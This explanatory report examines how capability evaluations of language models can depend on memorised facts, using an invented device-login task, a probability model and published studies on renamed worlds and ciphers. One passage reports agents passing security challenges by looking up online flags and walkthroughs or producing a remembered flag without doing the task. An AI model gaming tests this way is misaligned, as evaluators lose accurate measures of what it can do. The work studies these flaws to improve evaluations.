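# Capability evaluations that depend on memorised facts

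## What it means for a test task to depend on a memorised fact

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Companies, government institutes and university groups run these evaluations on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and usually report the share of tasks a model passes. Readers can be misled when they take that share as a measure of a skill, such as repairing software or finding security holes. Passing some tasks depends less on the skill than on whether the model remembers one particular fact from its training, such as the password a manufacturer sets on every unit of a device.

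A task's *target capability* is the skill its author wants to measure. A *memorised fact* is a specific piece of information that a model holds from training and that the task does not supply. *Recall* is producing that fact when the task calls for it. A model can hold a fact and still fail to recall it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites the "reversal curse", in which a model answers a question correctly in one direction but fails in the other. For example, it might correctly name a person's mother but fail to name that person when asked who the mother's child is.

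The general concern is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of people, and it applies to tests of models with little change.

### The parts of an agent task

The simplest evaluation consists of a question, a reply and a rule for marking the reply. In an agent task, the model works through many steps, issuing commands and reading their results. UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, contains a short example. It is a *capture-the-flag task*, a security exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string, the flag. The model's prompt contains the flag's format and instructions to find the flag. The model can run shell commands and Python code in a sandbox, an isolated Linux machine that holds the challenge files. It has three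 attempts at an answer and a limit of 30 messages. It passes if the flag appears anywhere in its submitted answer.

The *harness* is the software that gives a model its prompt, tools and limits and records its result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the tests, from an agent harness, which lets the model act, but this section treats them as one. The harness keeps a *transcript*, the full record of a run, including the model's messages, its commands and their results. Careful task authors write a *reference solution* to check that the task can be solved.

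Besides these parts, the model draws on what it learned in training, including general skills, loose associations between words, and some passages it can reproduce almost exactly. Nwadike and colleagues use "memorisation" only for the near-exact reproduction of text. Their example, a multiple-choice question from the widely used exam-style benchmark MMLU, asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. They note that even a person who has never met the term typically cannot derive it from the prompt. However, the wording of the correct option, "appeal to ignorance", gives a strong hint. Such a question is fine in a test of knowledge, which is meant to measure recall, but it causes problems in a test meant to measure something else.

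Whether recall succeeds also depends on the *setting*, the combination of device, prompt wording and model version used for the task. A rephrased prompt or a newer model can change the outcome. A different device can too, because manufacturers change their factory logins.

### A device with its factory login

In an invented example task, the sandbox holds two machines on a private network with no route to the internet: a workstation, on which the model can run commands, and a small network device of a known make. The prompt gives the device's address and product number and asks how many days the device keeps its logs. The answer is a number in the device's settings, and the scorer checks whether the model's number matches it. The device requires a username and password. It still accepts the pair that the manufacturer prints in its public manual, but the prompt does not mention that pair.

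Suppose first that the author wants to measure skill in administering the device, which means finding the right menu or command, reading its output, and telling the log setting apart from similar ones. The model has to log in before it can do any of this. If it doesn't recall the factory login, it never sees the settings, and its run yields no information about its skill as an administrator. The factory login is a *prerequisite fact*, one the model needs in order to reach the part of the task that tests the target capability.

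Now suppose the author wants to measure whether a model can find a credential in local documents. The author copies the same login into a handover note and puts the note among other files on the workstation. The model is meant to search the files, recognise the note and use the login it contains. But a model that recalls the factory username and password can log in and report the number without opening any documents. In this version the login is a *shortcut fact*, one that lets the model pass without using the target capability.

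The device, the password and the scorer are the same in both versions. Nobody could classify the login by inspecting the login, then; one has to know what the task is for. An evaluator might even hold that knowing factory logins is part of an intruder's skill, in which case recall belongs to the target capability and the first version has no flaw. That seems a defensible choice if the evaluator makes it beforehand and reports it. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft guide whose first section deals with defining an evaluation's objectives, ahead of the sections on running it and reporting the results. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has since changed its name to CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

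### A famous sequence and a fresh one

The same dependence can arise in a task that consists only of text. Suppose a task asks a model to continue a list of numbers, to test whether it can work out a rule from examples. A model that continues 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 with 21 may have worked out that each number is the sum of the two before it, or it may have reproduced the next item of the Fibonacci sequence, which appears in many textbooks and web pages. In the newly generated list 4, 1, 8, 12, 23, 38, 64, each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it plus three, so the next is 105. The arithmetic is barely harder, but the training data is unlikely to contain this list, and the model has to find the rule.

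The Fibonacci sequence is a shortcut fact in this test, but a famous sequence can also be a prerequisite. For example, a test of reversal might require a model to work out the four digits that follow 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 and write them in reverse order. The list is the opening of pi, so the answer is 8, 5, 3, 5. A model that doesn't recognise pi can't work out which digits to reverse, so it fails even if it is good at reversal.

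### Two errors in opposite directions

A model needs both skill and recall to pass a task when the fact is a prerequisite, but either one is enough when the fact is a shortcut. This simplification treats skill and recall as all-or-nothing and ignores lucky guesses and any other way of passing.

| The model | Result if the fact is a prerequisite | Result if the fact is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| has the skill and recalls the fact | pass | pass |
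| has the skill, does not recall the fact | **fail, wrongly** | pass |
| lacks the skill, recalls the fact | fail | **pass, wrongly** |
| lacks both | fail | fail |

Each design gives a misleading result in one row. A model that is a capable administrator fails the administration task because it doesn't know the password, and a model that cannot search documents passes the document-search task because it already knows the password. A real score averages over many tasks and runs, so it mixes the rows in proportions that cannot be worked out from the score alone.

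Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also divide the threats to agent benchmarks into causes of underestimation, such as missing tools and over-strict marking, and causes of overestimation, such as looked-up answers and hard-coded solutions. Their table has no separate entry for a remembered fact, which would be hard to place because the same fact can produce either error. People who design school and professional examinations have long used a term that is relevant to underestimation, "accessibility". The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as the degree to which test items let as many test takers as possible show their standing on the target construct unimpeded. An administration task that doesn't state the login it requires is inaccessible in this sense to every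 model that does not recall the login.

Which error does more damage depends on how the score is used. In a test for dangerous hacking ability, a wrongful fail makes a model look safer than it is. When a firm uses a test to choose a coding assistant, a wrongful pass probably does more damage.

### Why neither error raises an alarm

Both errors are *silent failures*, meaning wrong or misleading scores with no error, warning or visible fault. In the first, the device refuses the login, and the refusal appears as a line of text in the output of the model's command. Refused commands are common in agent work. Even when a tool itself reports an error, Inspect by default passes it to the model so that the model can continue, according to UK AISI's *Custom Tools*. The model tries a few more passwords, gives up, and submits either a guess or a statement that it could not read the setting. The scorer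 finds no match with the right number and records a fail.

The locked-out model's failure counts in full as a wrong answer. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes three outcomes for each test item: a verdict on the model, an error when the machinery breaks down, and an unscored result when the scorer cannot reach a verdict. Normally, only verdicts enter the average. In a worked example with one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grader verdict, the reported accuracy is 0.5 because only the first two items count. The locked-out model receives a valid zero, the same score as a model that logged in and read the wrong setting. A crashed sandbox would have been much easier to notice, because by default Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first item with an error, according to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*.

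A wrongful pass is quieter still, because no step of the run fails. The scorer receives the right number and awards the point.

The reference solution doesn't help much with the locked-out model either. The task's author knows the login and types it into the solution, so the check succeeds. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes the general pattern from his work as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Task authors write down an answer they already know, and nobody notices that the instructions omit something until reading the solution.

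### Contamination, lookup and missing information

*Training contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues separate a milder form, in which the model has trained on the benchmark's practice examples, from a more severe one, in which it has trained on the test items or near copies of them. The device task needs neither. Its author may have written it last week and shown it to no one, while the login has stood in public manuals for years and entered the training data along with everything else. The standard remedy for contamination, a secret or newly written test set, therefore leaves the dependence on the login untouched. (For the number sequences a new list does help, because there the fact is the sequence itself.)

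Contamination and shortcut facts overlap when the memorised fact is the benchmark's own answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes a run in which an agent built on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted a published capture-the-flag challenge. The agent was supposed to download a program and make it reveal the flag through a help option. Every download failed, the local files were empty, and the agent never ran the program. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag from its own reasoning, and the benchmark recorded a success. Training data is the most likely source of the flag, and if so, the run is an example of both problems.

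A model can also look an answer up while the test is running. In a 2025 account of cheating in its own evaluations, CAISI calls this solution contamination and points out that it can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model. In its past runs on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from human competitions, it found three cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 used an online flag or walkthrough to solve a challenge, and one where OpenAI's o3 did. Such a lookup leaves a command and a retrieved page in the transcript, whereas recall may leave only the answer. Cutting off the internet stops a model from finding a walkthrough, but it can also make a task depend more on memorised facts. In the device task, it stops the administrator from reading the manual, as a human administrator would. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats lookup on live-web tasks as part of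 the capability, and one could say the same of reading manuals.

Lastly, some tasks depend on information that they omit and that no solver could already have. Anthropic cites a fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, where a task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check one particular location. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen tasks deliberately built this way. They depend on private conventions and specialised routines that are supplied in a separate document, such as a baseline denominator of 235 where 240 would be just as reasonable. Given identical instructions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of 75 trials with the document and none of 75 without it.

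Some models have memorised the factory login, unlike a private convention, and this makes the omission harder to notice. Anthropic advises that when frontier models score 0% over many trials, the task is most often broken. That check would catch the private conventions but miss the login, because if even one model has memorised the password and uses it to read the setting, the pass rate rises above zero and the task looks difficult but sound.

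## Why the score alone cannot show the dependence

A reading test should measure how well people understand a passage they have never seen. If a few test takers already know the passage by heart, their scores will be too high, and nobody can identify them from the scores alone. The theory that psychologists developed for such tests explains why we cannot tell from a pass rate whether it depends on a memorised fact, and what extra evidence could show this.

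### Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of construct validity. In the paper, a construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from test performance. Construct validity matters most when no outside standard is good enough to check the test against. Evaluators of language models usually lack such a standard. For example, there is no agreed, independent measure of skill in administering network devices. Without one, evaluators have to work out what explains the differences between scores.

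One of their examples is close to the case of memorised facts. People might do well on a test of mechanical comprehension because they understand how machines work, or because they know about specific topics such as gears. An earlier study examined groups of items within such a test and rejected the idea that knowledge of specific topics contributed much to the scores. The total scores would not have settled the question, because a person who knew about gears and a person who understood machines could have earned the same total.

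Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, distinguished two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to that construct. He called the second problem *construct-irrelevant variance* and divided it into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. A test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading is irrelevantly difficult for poor readers, who score below what they know. A sight-reading test is irrelevantly easy for a musician who has already practised the piece. In an agent task, a prerequisite fact creates irrelevant difficulty for models that do not recall it, and a shortcut fact creates irrelevant easiness for models that do.

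Running the test again does not reveal the dependence, because a model that always recalls the login benefits from it every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks in general: a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it should measure.

### What benchmark makers report and check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how far the makers of language-model benchmarks follow this theory. They searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its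 authors drew.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of cases, what was measured combined several abilities, so one ability could easily substitute for another. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3%, and it records whether the model's answer was right but not how the model reached it.

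The decimal places in these percentages overstate their precision. One primary reviewer coded each article. A second reviewer recoded 46 of them, and agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so its figures may not hold for the agent evaluations that companies and government institutes run.

If a benchmark requires world knowledge that it is not meant to measure, Bean and colleagues recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores, so that a model does not lose marks for lacking it. They discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is meant to measure reasoning but also requires arithmetic. Its makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build a remedy into the benchmark itself, so that the score does not depend on whether each evaluator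 supplies one. For the device task, the equivalent would be to include the login in the prompt.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) state that an agent task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. They call this task validity and include it in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, along with outcome validity, which is whether a positive result from the scorer means that the agent did the task. A prerequisite fact violates the "if" condition because an agent that has the capability but doesn't know the fact can fail, while a shortcut fact violates the "only if" condition because an agent that knows it can pass without the capability.

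Their best-known example involves no memorised fact, but it shows how little one can learn from a score. τ-bench tests agents that deal with customers, and some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the airline's rules and decline. The scorer only checks that the agent left the records unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes every such task. These tasks make up 6% of the retail set and 38% of the airline set, so the empty agent scores 38% on the airline set, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Someone who saw only these two scores would think both agents were mediocre and about equally skilled.

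Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found task-validity problems in seven. The check most relevant to memorised facts requires the prompt to state the correct versions of tools and packages. Another recommends an automatic solver to show that the task works, but such a solver contains whatever its author knew, like the reference solution for the device task. They also advise looking for odd results in pilot runs. Agents that consistently fail easy tasks may be facing impossible ones, and agents that succeed only on difficult tasks may have found shortcuts. This would reveal some dependence on memorised facts, but it requires judging each task's difficulty independently of the agents' scores.

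Safety research has a stricter standard on paper. In the rubric from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), one sign of reasonable construct validity is that a study has tested and ruled out memorisation as an alternative explanation, or at least addressed it. An evaluator with only a pass rate cannot meet that condition.

### One score from many combinations

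*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores mix memorisation, generalisation from training data and reliance on surface wording. A small probability model, made for this report with invented numbers, shows why nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

Take a task with a prerequisite fact, such as the device administration task. Let *k* be the chance that the model recalls the fact. If it does not, let *a* be the chance that it gets the fact another way, for example by guessing the password or finding it in a file. Let *c* be the chance that it does the rest of the task once it has the fact. The model obtains the fact with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)*a*, so

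P(pass) = *c*[*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*]

Suppose first that there is no other way to get the fact, so *a* = 0 and the pass rate is *c* times *k*. A model with *k* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5 passes 45% of the time, and so does a model with *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.9. The first nearly always recalls the login but then fails the administration work half the time, while the second does the work well but recalls the login only half the time. Giving both models the password would raise the first model's pass rate to 50% and the second's to 90%.

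The dependence is even harder to infer from the score if the model can reach the fact by other routes. A model with *k* = 0.2, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.75 also scores 0.45. The score gives only one equation for three unknowns, and more runs would only make the estimate of 0.45 more precise.

The formula also covers shortcut facts, but the target capability is then part of *a* rather than *c*. In the document-search version of the device task, searching the files is the "other way" of getting the login, and *c* covers only logging in and reading off a number. If those last steps always succeed, the pass rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)*a*, which doesn't change when the values for recall (*k*) and search (*a*) are swapped. A model with *k* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.25 scores 0.85, and so does a model with *k* = 0.25 and *a* = 0.8.

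Comparing a language model's scores across tests tends to give only weak evidence of whether they reflect skill or memorised facts. Psychologists check whether a test correlates with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and correlates less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). If a score correlated more strongly with other tests of administration than with trivia quizzes, that would be some evidence of skill. But Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks across 591 models. Kearns argues that the "capabilities" which standard statistical methods extract from such scores are often stand-ins for model size. Larger models probably recall more facts and also have more skill, so almost any two tests will give similar rankings of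 models.

### Three conditions instead of one

Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest more powerful when it followed a deliberate intervention than when it followed whatever happened to occur in between. Here, an evaluator would run the device administration task in three conditions that differ only in the availability of the fact.

| Condition | What the model faces | Pass rate under the formula | Invented result |
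|---|---|---|---|
| Original (O) | factory login, not in the prompt | *c*[*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*] | 0.60 |
| Supplied (S) | factory login, printed in the prompt | *c* | 0.72 |
| Replaced (R) | new login, not in the prompt | *ca* | 0.18 |

With the login in the prompt, the model has the fact for certain and only the rest of the task remains, so *c* = S. With a new login that appears in no training data, recall cannot help and *k* drops out, so R = *ca* and therefore *a* = R/S. Putting both into the formula for the original condition gives O = *k*S + (1 − *k*)R, which rearranges to

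*k* = (O − R)/(S − R)

The value *k* is the original score's position on a scale from the replaced score (0) to the supplied score (1). The invented results give *c* = 0.72, *a* = 0.25 and *k* = 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. The original score of 0.60 understates the model's skill as an administrator by 0.12 and overstates by 0.42 how often the model would succeed on a device whose owner had changed the password.

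For the document-search version, the replaced condition is the most informative. The author changes the password on the device and in the handover note, so a model that still passes has either found the note or, very improbably, guessed the new password.

Researchers have run some experiments that change a fact and others that supply or withhold it. Estimating *k* takes many runs. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the invented results would give *k* a standard error of about 0.11, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.56 and 1. The uncertainty grows as S and R approach each other, and when they are equal the formula divides by zero. S and R are equal when the model can always get the fact some other way, or when it never completes the rest of the task.

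### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that supplying the fact changes nothing else. But a line in the prompt that gives the login also reveals that the device requires one and that this one works. If the hint raises S from 0.72 to 0.80, the estimate of *k* falls from 0.78 to 0.68, and the estimate of skill is too high. The estimate of skill can also be too low, and that of *k* too high, if the model overlooks the line or declines to use a password it finds in its instructions.

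Replacing the fact may mislead a model that remembers the old value, as well as preventing it from answering by recall. A model that confidently recalls the factory password may keep trying it until the device locks, or conclude that the device is faulty. Without that memory, it might have searched the files straight away. Suppose this effect halves R to 0.09. The estimate of *k* rises only slightly, to 0.81, but the estimate of *a* falls from 0.25 to 0.125. In the document-search version, where *a* contains the target capability, a model that searches well would therefore appear to search poorly.

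The new password may also be harder to guess than the old one. Factory passwords are often simple words, and a model may try "admin" without remembering anything about this make. If the true chance of getting the original login by other means were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the original score of 0.60 would imply a *k* of 0.67. The evaluator should choose a replacement that is about as guessable as the original. This is difficult because the most guessable passwords are also very common in training data.

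The formula uses the same *c* however the model got the fact, but searching and guessing use up messages. Under a limit of 30 messages, like the one in UK AISI's example task, a model that finds the login on its 25th message has five left for the rest of the task.

Averaging over tasks can give the wrong *k*, because recall and skill may be correlated across tasks. Suppose two tasks have *a* = 0. On the first, the model always recalls the fact and always does the rest of the task, and on the second it never does either. The averages are O = 0.5, S = 0.5 and R = 0, so the formula gives *k* = 1, although the model recalled only one of the two facts. Calculating *k* separately for each task avoids this error, but *k* cannot be estimated for the second task because S and R are both zero.

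Some evidence suggests that models do better on questions they are familiar with. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions. On average, they scored 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they could not, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without seeing the choices. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because the questions that models can reconstruct may also be easier in other ways. The study also compared larger and smaller models from the same provider and found that the larger model's advantage was on questions it was less familiar with. The authors treat this only as supporting evidence, partly because one of the comparisons rests on just 90 questions, but it is a reason to doubt that larger models do better merely because they remember more.

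Some failures are visible in the result. If O is higher than S, the formula gives a *k* above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so either the sample was too small or one of the assumptions is wrong.

### When many items share one fact

Quirks of this sort can cancel out over a large set of tasks only if the errors belong to individual items. Kearns describes the reasoning for using many questions, which is that each has its own peculiarities, such as confusing wording, and a large number of questions can overcome them. This reasoning fails when a single fact affects many items at once.

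Consider a suite of 40 items, ten of which require the same factory login. Let *c* be 0.8 on every item and *a* be 0. A model version that recalls the login passes 32 items on average and scores 0.8. If the next version has the same skill but no longer recalls the login, it passes an average of 24 of the 30 items that do not need the login and none of the other ten, so its score falls to 0.6.

Ordinary error bars would not reveal the dependence. If we treat the 40 items as independent, the difference of 0.2 is two standard errors, about the threshold for significance in a conventional test. The test would correctly detect a change but would not show that a single password caused it.

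Sharing a fact across items also makes scores less stable when the model recalls that fact only some of the time. Suppose the model recalls the login for all ten items in half of its passes through the suite, and for none in the other half. The suite's expected score is then 0.8 when the model recalls the login and 0.6 when it doesn't. If the ten items had needed ten unrelated facts, each with an even chance of recall, the average would still be 0.7, but the variation due to recall would be about a third as large.

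A reader cannot tell from a published average of 0.6 that ten tasks involving the same device all failed. Results for individual items show this and make the cause easier to find. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without such data it is hard to reason about what drives performance on a benchmark. Even item results can only suggest that the model failed because it didn't know the device's login, since the ten tasks may also share a difficult skill.

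### Whether recall is part of the capability

One could fairly object that recall should not count as a nuisance, since human experts rely on remembered facts all the time. Knowing the common factory logins, for example, makes someone a better network engineer. A test that removed everything a model remembers would be a poor guide to what the model can do in practice.

Messick gives this objection some support. He called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. He also allowed that heavy reading demands are no flaw in a test meant only to predict performance in work that involves reading.

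The opposing argument is that a score resting on one fact does not carry over to settings without it. In the invented example, the model's pass rate drops from 0.60 to 0.18 when the owner changes the password. Experts depend less on any one fact, because they know many such facts and can usually look up one they have forgotten. Cronbach and Meehl report the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's view that a test that responds to coaching is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves a pupil's schoolwork, but a poor measure if it improves only the score. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned thousands of factory logins will do better on real devices, and a test should register that gain, but a model that has learned only the login in the test has gained very little beyond a higher score.

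The two sides disagree less once they say what the score is supposed to support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts two accounts of validity. One, which it links to Borsboom's work, treats validity as a feature of the test or its results, for instance because the construct causes the measured outcome. The other, taken from Kane, treats it as a feature of a particular inference, so the evaluator has to state the inference and the conditions under which it holds. Kane's approach suits this dispute better because it does not require "capability" to have one correct boundary.

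The original score of 0.60 supports the claim that the model can read the settings of this make of device while the factory login is still in place, because recalling the login is part of that ability. It is too low for the claim that the model can administer the device for an owner who gives it the password. The right figure there is 0.72, the score with the password supplied. For the claim that the model can get into a device whose owner has changed the password, the right figure is 0.18, and the original score is more than three times that.

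None of the three scores supports the claim that the model knows factory logins in general, because they involve only one login. One remembered password is weak evidence of expertise, even if recall counts as part of the capability. An evaluator who accepts the argument from human expertise and counts recall should therefore test it on many devices from many makers.

An evaluator who chooses the claim after seeing the scores can always find one that fits. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends stating the intended interpretation, the population, how the test will be run and the decision it will inform before treating a difference in scores as a difference in capability. Cronbach and Meehl held that a test user who rejects the author's definition of the construct must validate the test afresh. A company that has changed the passwords on all its devices is in that position when it reads a published score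 of 0.60, because it cannot calculate the score it needs from that number. It needs the supplied score if it plans to give the model its passwords, and the replaced score if it wants to know whether the model could break in.

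## Experiments that change the fact

Several experiments resemble the replaced condition of the three-condition estimate. That condition changes a single password, while these experiments change names, numbers or conventions throughout a test, sometimes thousands of facts at once.

### Parallel real and invented worlds

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses two matching sets of more than 6,000 documents each. One set describes real people, places and organisations, and the other describes the same world under invented names, so that a model can't use what it remembers about the real ones.

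The researchers sampled a densely connected network of about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". A language model then renamed everything that had a proper name. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. Each new name suited the same type of thing as the original, and related names stayed related, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The researchers also shifted all dates by 39 years, which preserved their order and the intervals between them.

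Next, a language model turned the facts into articles. It wrote the invented version first, because a model writing about a real country such as Austria may add memorised facts about it. Substituting the real names into the same sentences then produced the real version. As a final filter, the researchers told a model that each invented page described something real under a false name, asked it to guess what, and discarded the pages it guessed correctly. Two of the researchers also checked 798 facts against the text of 28 pages and found no contradictions.

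Models did two tasks in each world. The first was to answer 1,200 questions that each combined two to four facts from different pages. For example, to name the person Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named after, a model had to connect Reynolds to Vancouver and Vancouver to George Vancouver. The matching question was about Derek Veylan, who comes from Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. The second task was to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. It used 1,000 pairs of pages, and the shortest route had a median length of five.

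Gu and colleagues define the *knowledge advantage gap* as the score in the real world minus the score in the invented one. They score answers to the questions from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The table gives the gap in points for four models.

| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated search | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 |
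| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 |

Without documents, the models scored between 17 and 22 on questions about the real world and below 2 on questions about the invented one. The low scores are expected, since nobody can say where the invented Derek Veylan comes from without reading about him. The difference confirms that the renaming worked and that the models can answer some of the real questions from memory.

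A single search before answering helped in both worlds but helped more in the real one, so the gap widened. GPT-5-mini's score rose to 49.8 with real names and 24.4 with invented ones. When it alternated between searching and reasoning, it reached 54.3 and 38.1, and the gap narrowed. A narrower gap is an improvement only if the invented-world score rises. The gap for gpt-oss-20b also narrowed, but only because its real-world score fell from 41.0 to 30.7, while its invented-world score fell from 20.2 to 18.4. Gu and colleagues report that the gpt-oss models struggled with the prompt format of the repeated search.

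In the last column, each model received ten documents that included all the ones it needed. All four models did better in the invented world than in the real one, which Gu and colleagues attribute to memories that interfere with reading when the names are real. The models could evidently reason about Metronis as well as about Vancouver, so most of the gap in the search conditions came from differences in finding the documents. For GPT-5-mini, the first five results of a single search included 56.1% of the needed documents in the real world and 45.0% in the invented one. The search software uses a language model to index the documents, so familiar names may help the software as well as the model under test.

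Reading helped less with the navigation task. When GPT-5-mini saw only the names of the links, it reached 50.8% of its targets in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one, a gap of 31.0 points. With the full text of each page, it reached 52.3% and 30.6%. Across the six models tested, the gap ranged from 15.4 to 31.0 points with link names only and from 9.1 to 21.7 points with the full text.

The models' written reasoning shows them recalling facts. One model heading for the Brussels metropolitan area noted that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With link names only, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's included at least one name that had not appeared on any visited page. With page text, the shares fell to 35% and 15%. These remarks are better evidence of recall than the gap is, because they identify the remembered fact, while the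 gap only measures the combined contribution of a very large number of facts.

### Common and rare versions of one procedure

Earlier experiments changed the procedure a model had to carry out, using one version that is common on the web and one that is rare. The best known used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. Anyone who can decode one of the 25 possible shifts can decode the rest by the same method.

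McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences written in a shift cipher, for each shift. The prompt always named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are also the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. Textbooks use a shift of one as the simplest example, Julius Caesar used three, and online forums use 13 to hide text such as spoilers.

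The low score for a shift of two is hard to explain by difficulty, because GPT-4 did well on shifts of one and three. Frequency does not fully explain the scores either, because GPT-4 did worse on a shift of 13 than on one and three, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4. The experiment also does not show whether GPT-4 memorised the table of letter pairs for a common shift or only had more practice with it. If the test is meant to measure the ability to follow a stated rule, a memorised table is a shortcut fact.

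Other pairs of tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It was right 33% of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to assumptions that are usually left unstated. Arithmetic is normally in base ten, for instance, and lists in the programming language Python start at position zero. The experimenters stated a different assumption and kept the rest of the task the same. For example, 14 plus 25 is 39 in base ten but 40 in base nine. Models such as GPT-4 often did better than chance under the new assumptions but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

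### Sequences the model has seen too often

Accuracy depends on how familiar the answer is, as well as how familiar the procedure is. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Its mistakes tended to be fluent. Given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

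Famous quotations are an extreme case. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Memo Trap, the model must complete a well-known phrase with an unusual ending. An item of this kind might call for a line that ends in "problem" and then supply "To be, or not to be, that is the". Larger models were more likely to give the famous ending despite the instruction.

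Recalling the memorised sequence causes the failure in these items, so the sequence is neither a prerequisite nor a shortcut. A model that had not been trained on *Hamlet* would not fail this way. The factory password can cause the same problem in the device task once the owner has changed it.

### What has changed in newer models

The large differences between common and rare versions shrank once companies began training models to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the earlier study with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Its accuracy was about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, including ciphers and acronyms.

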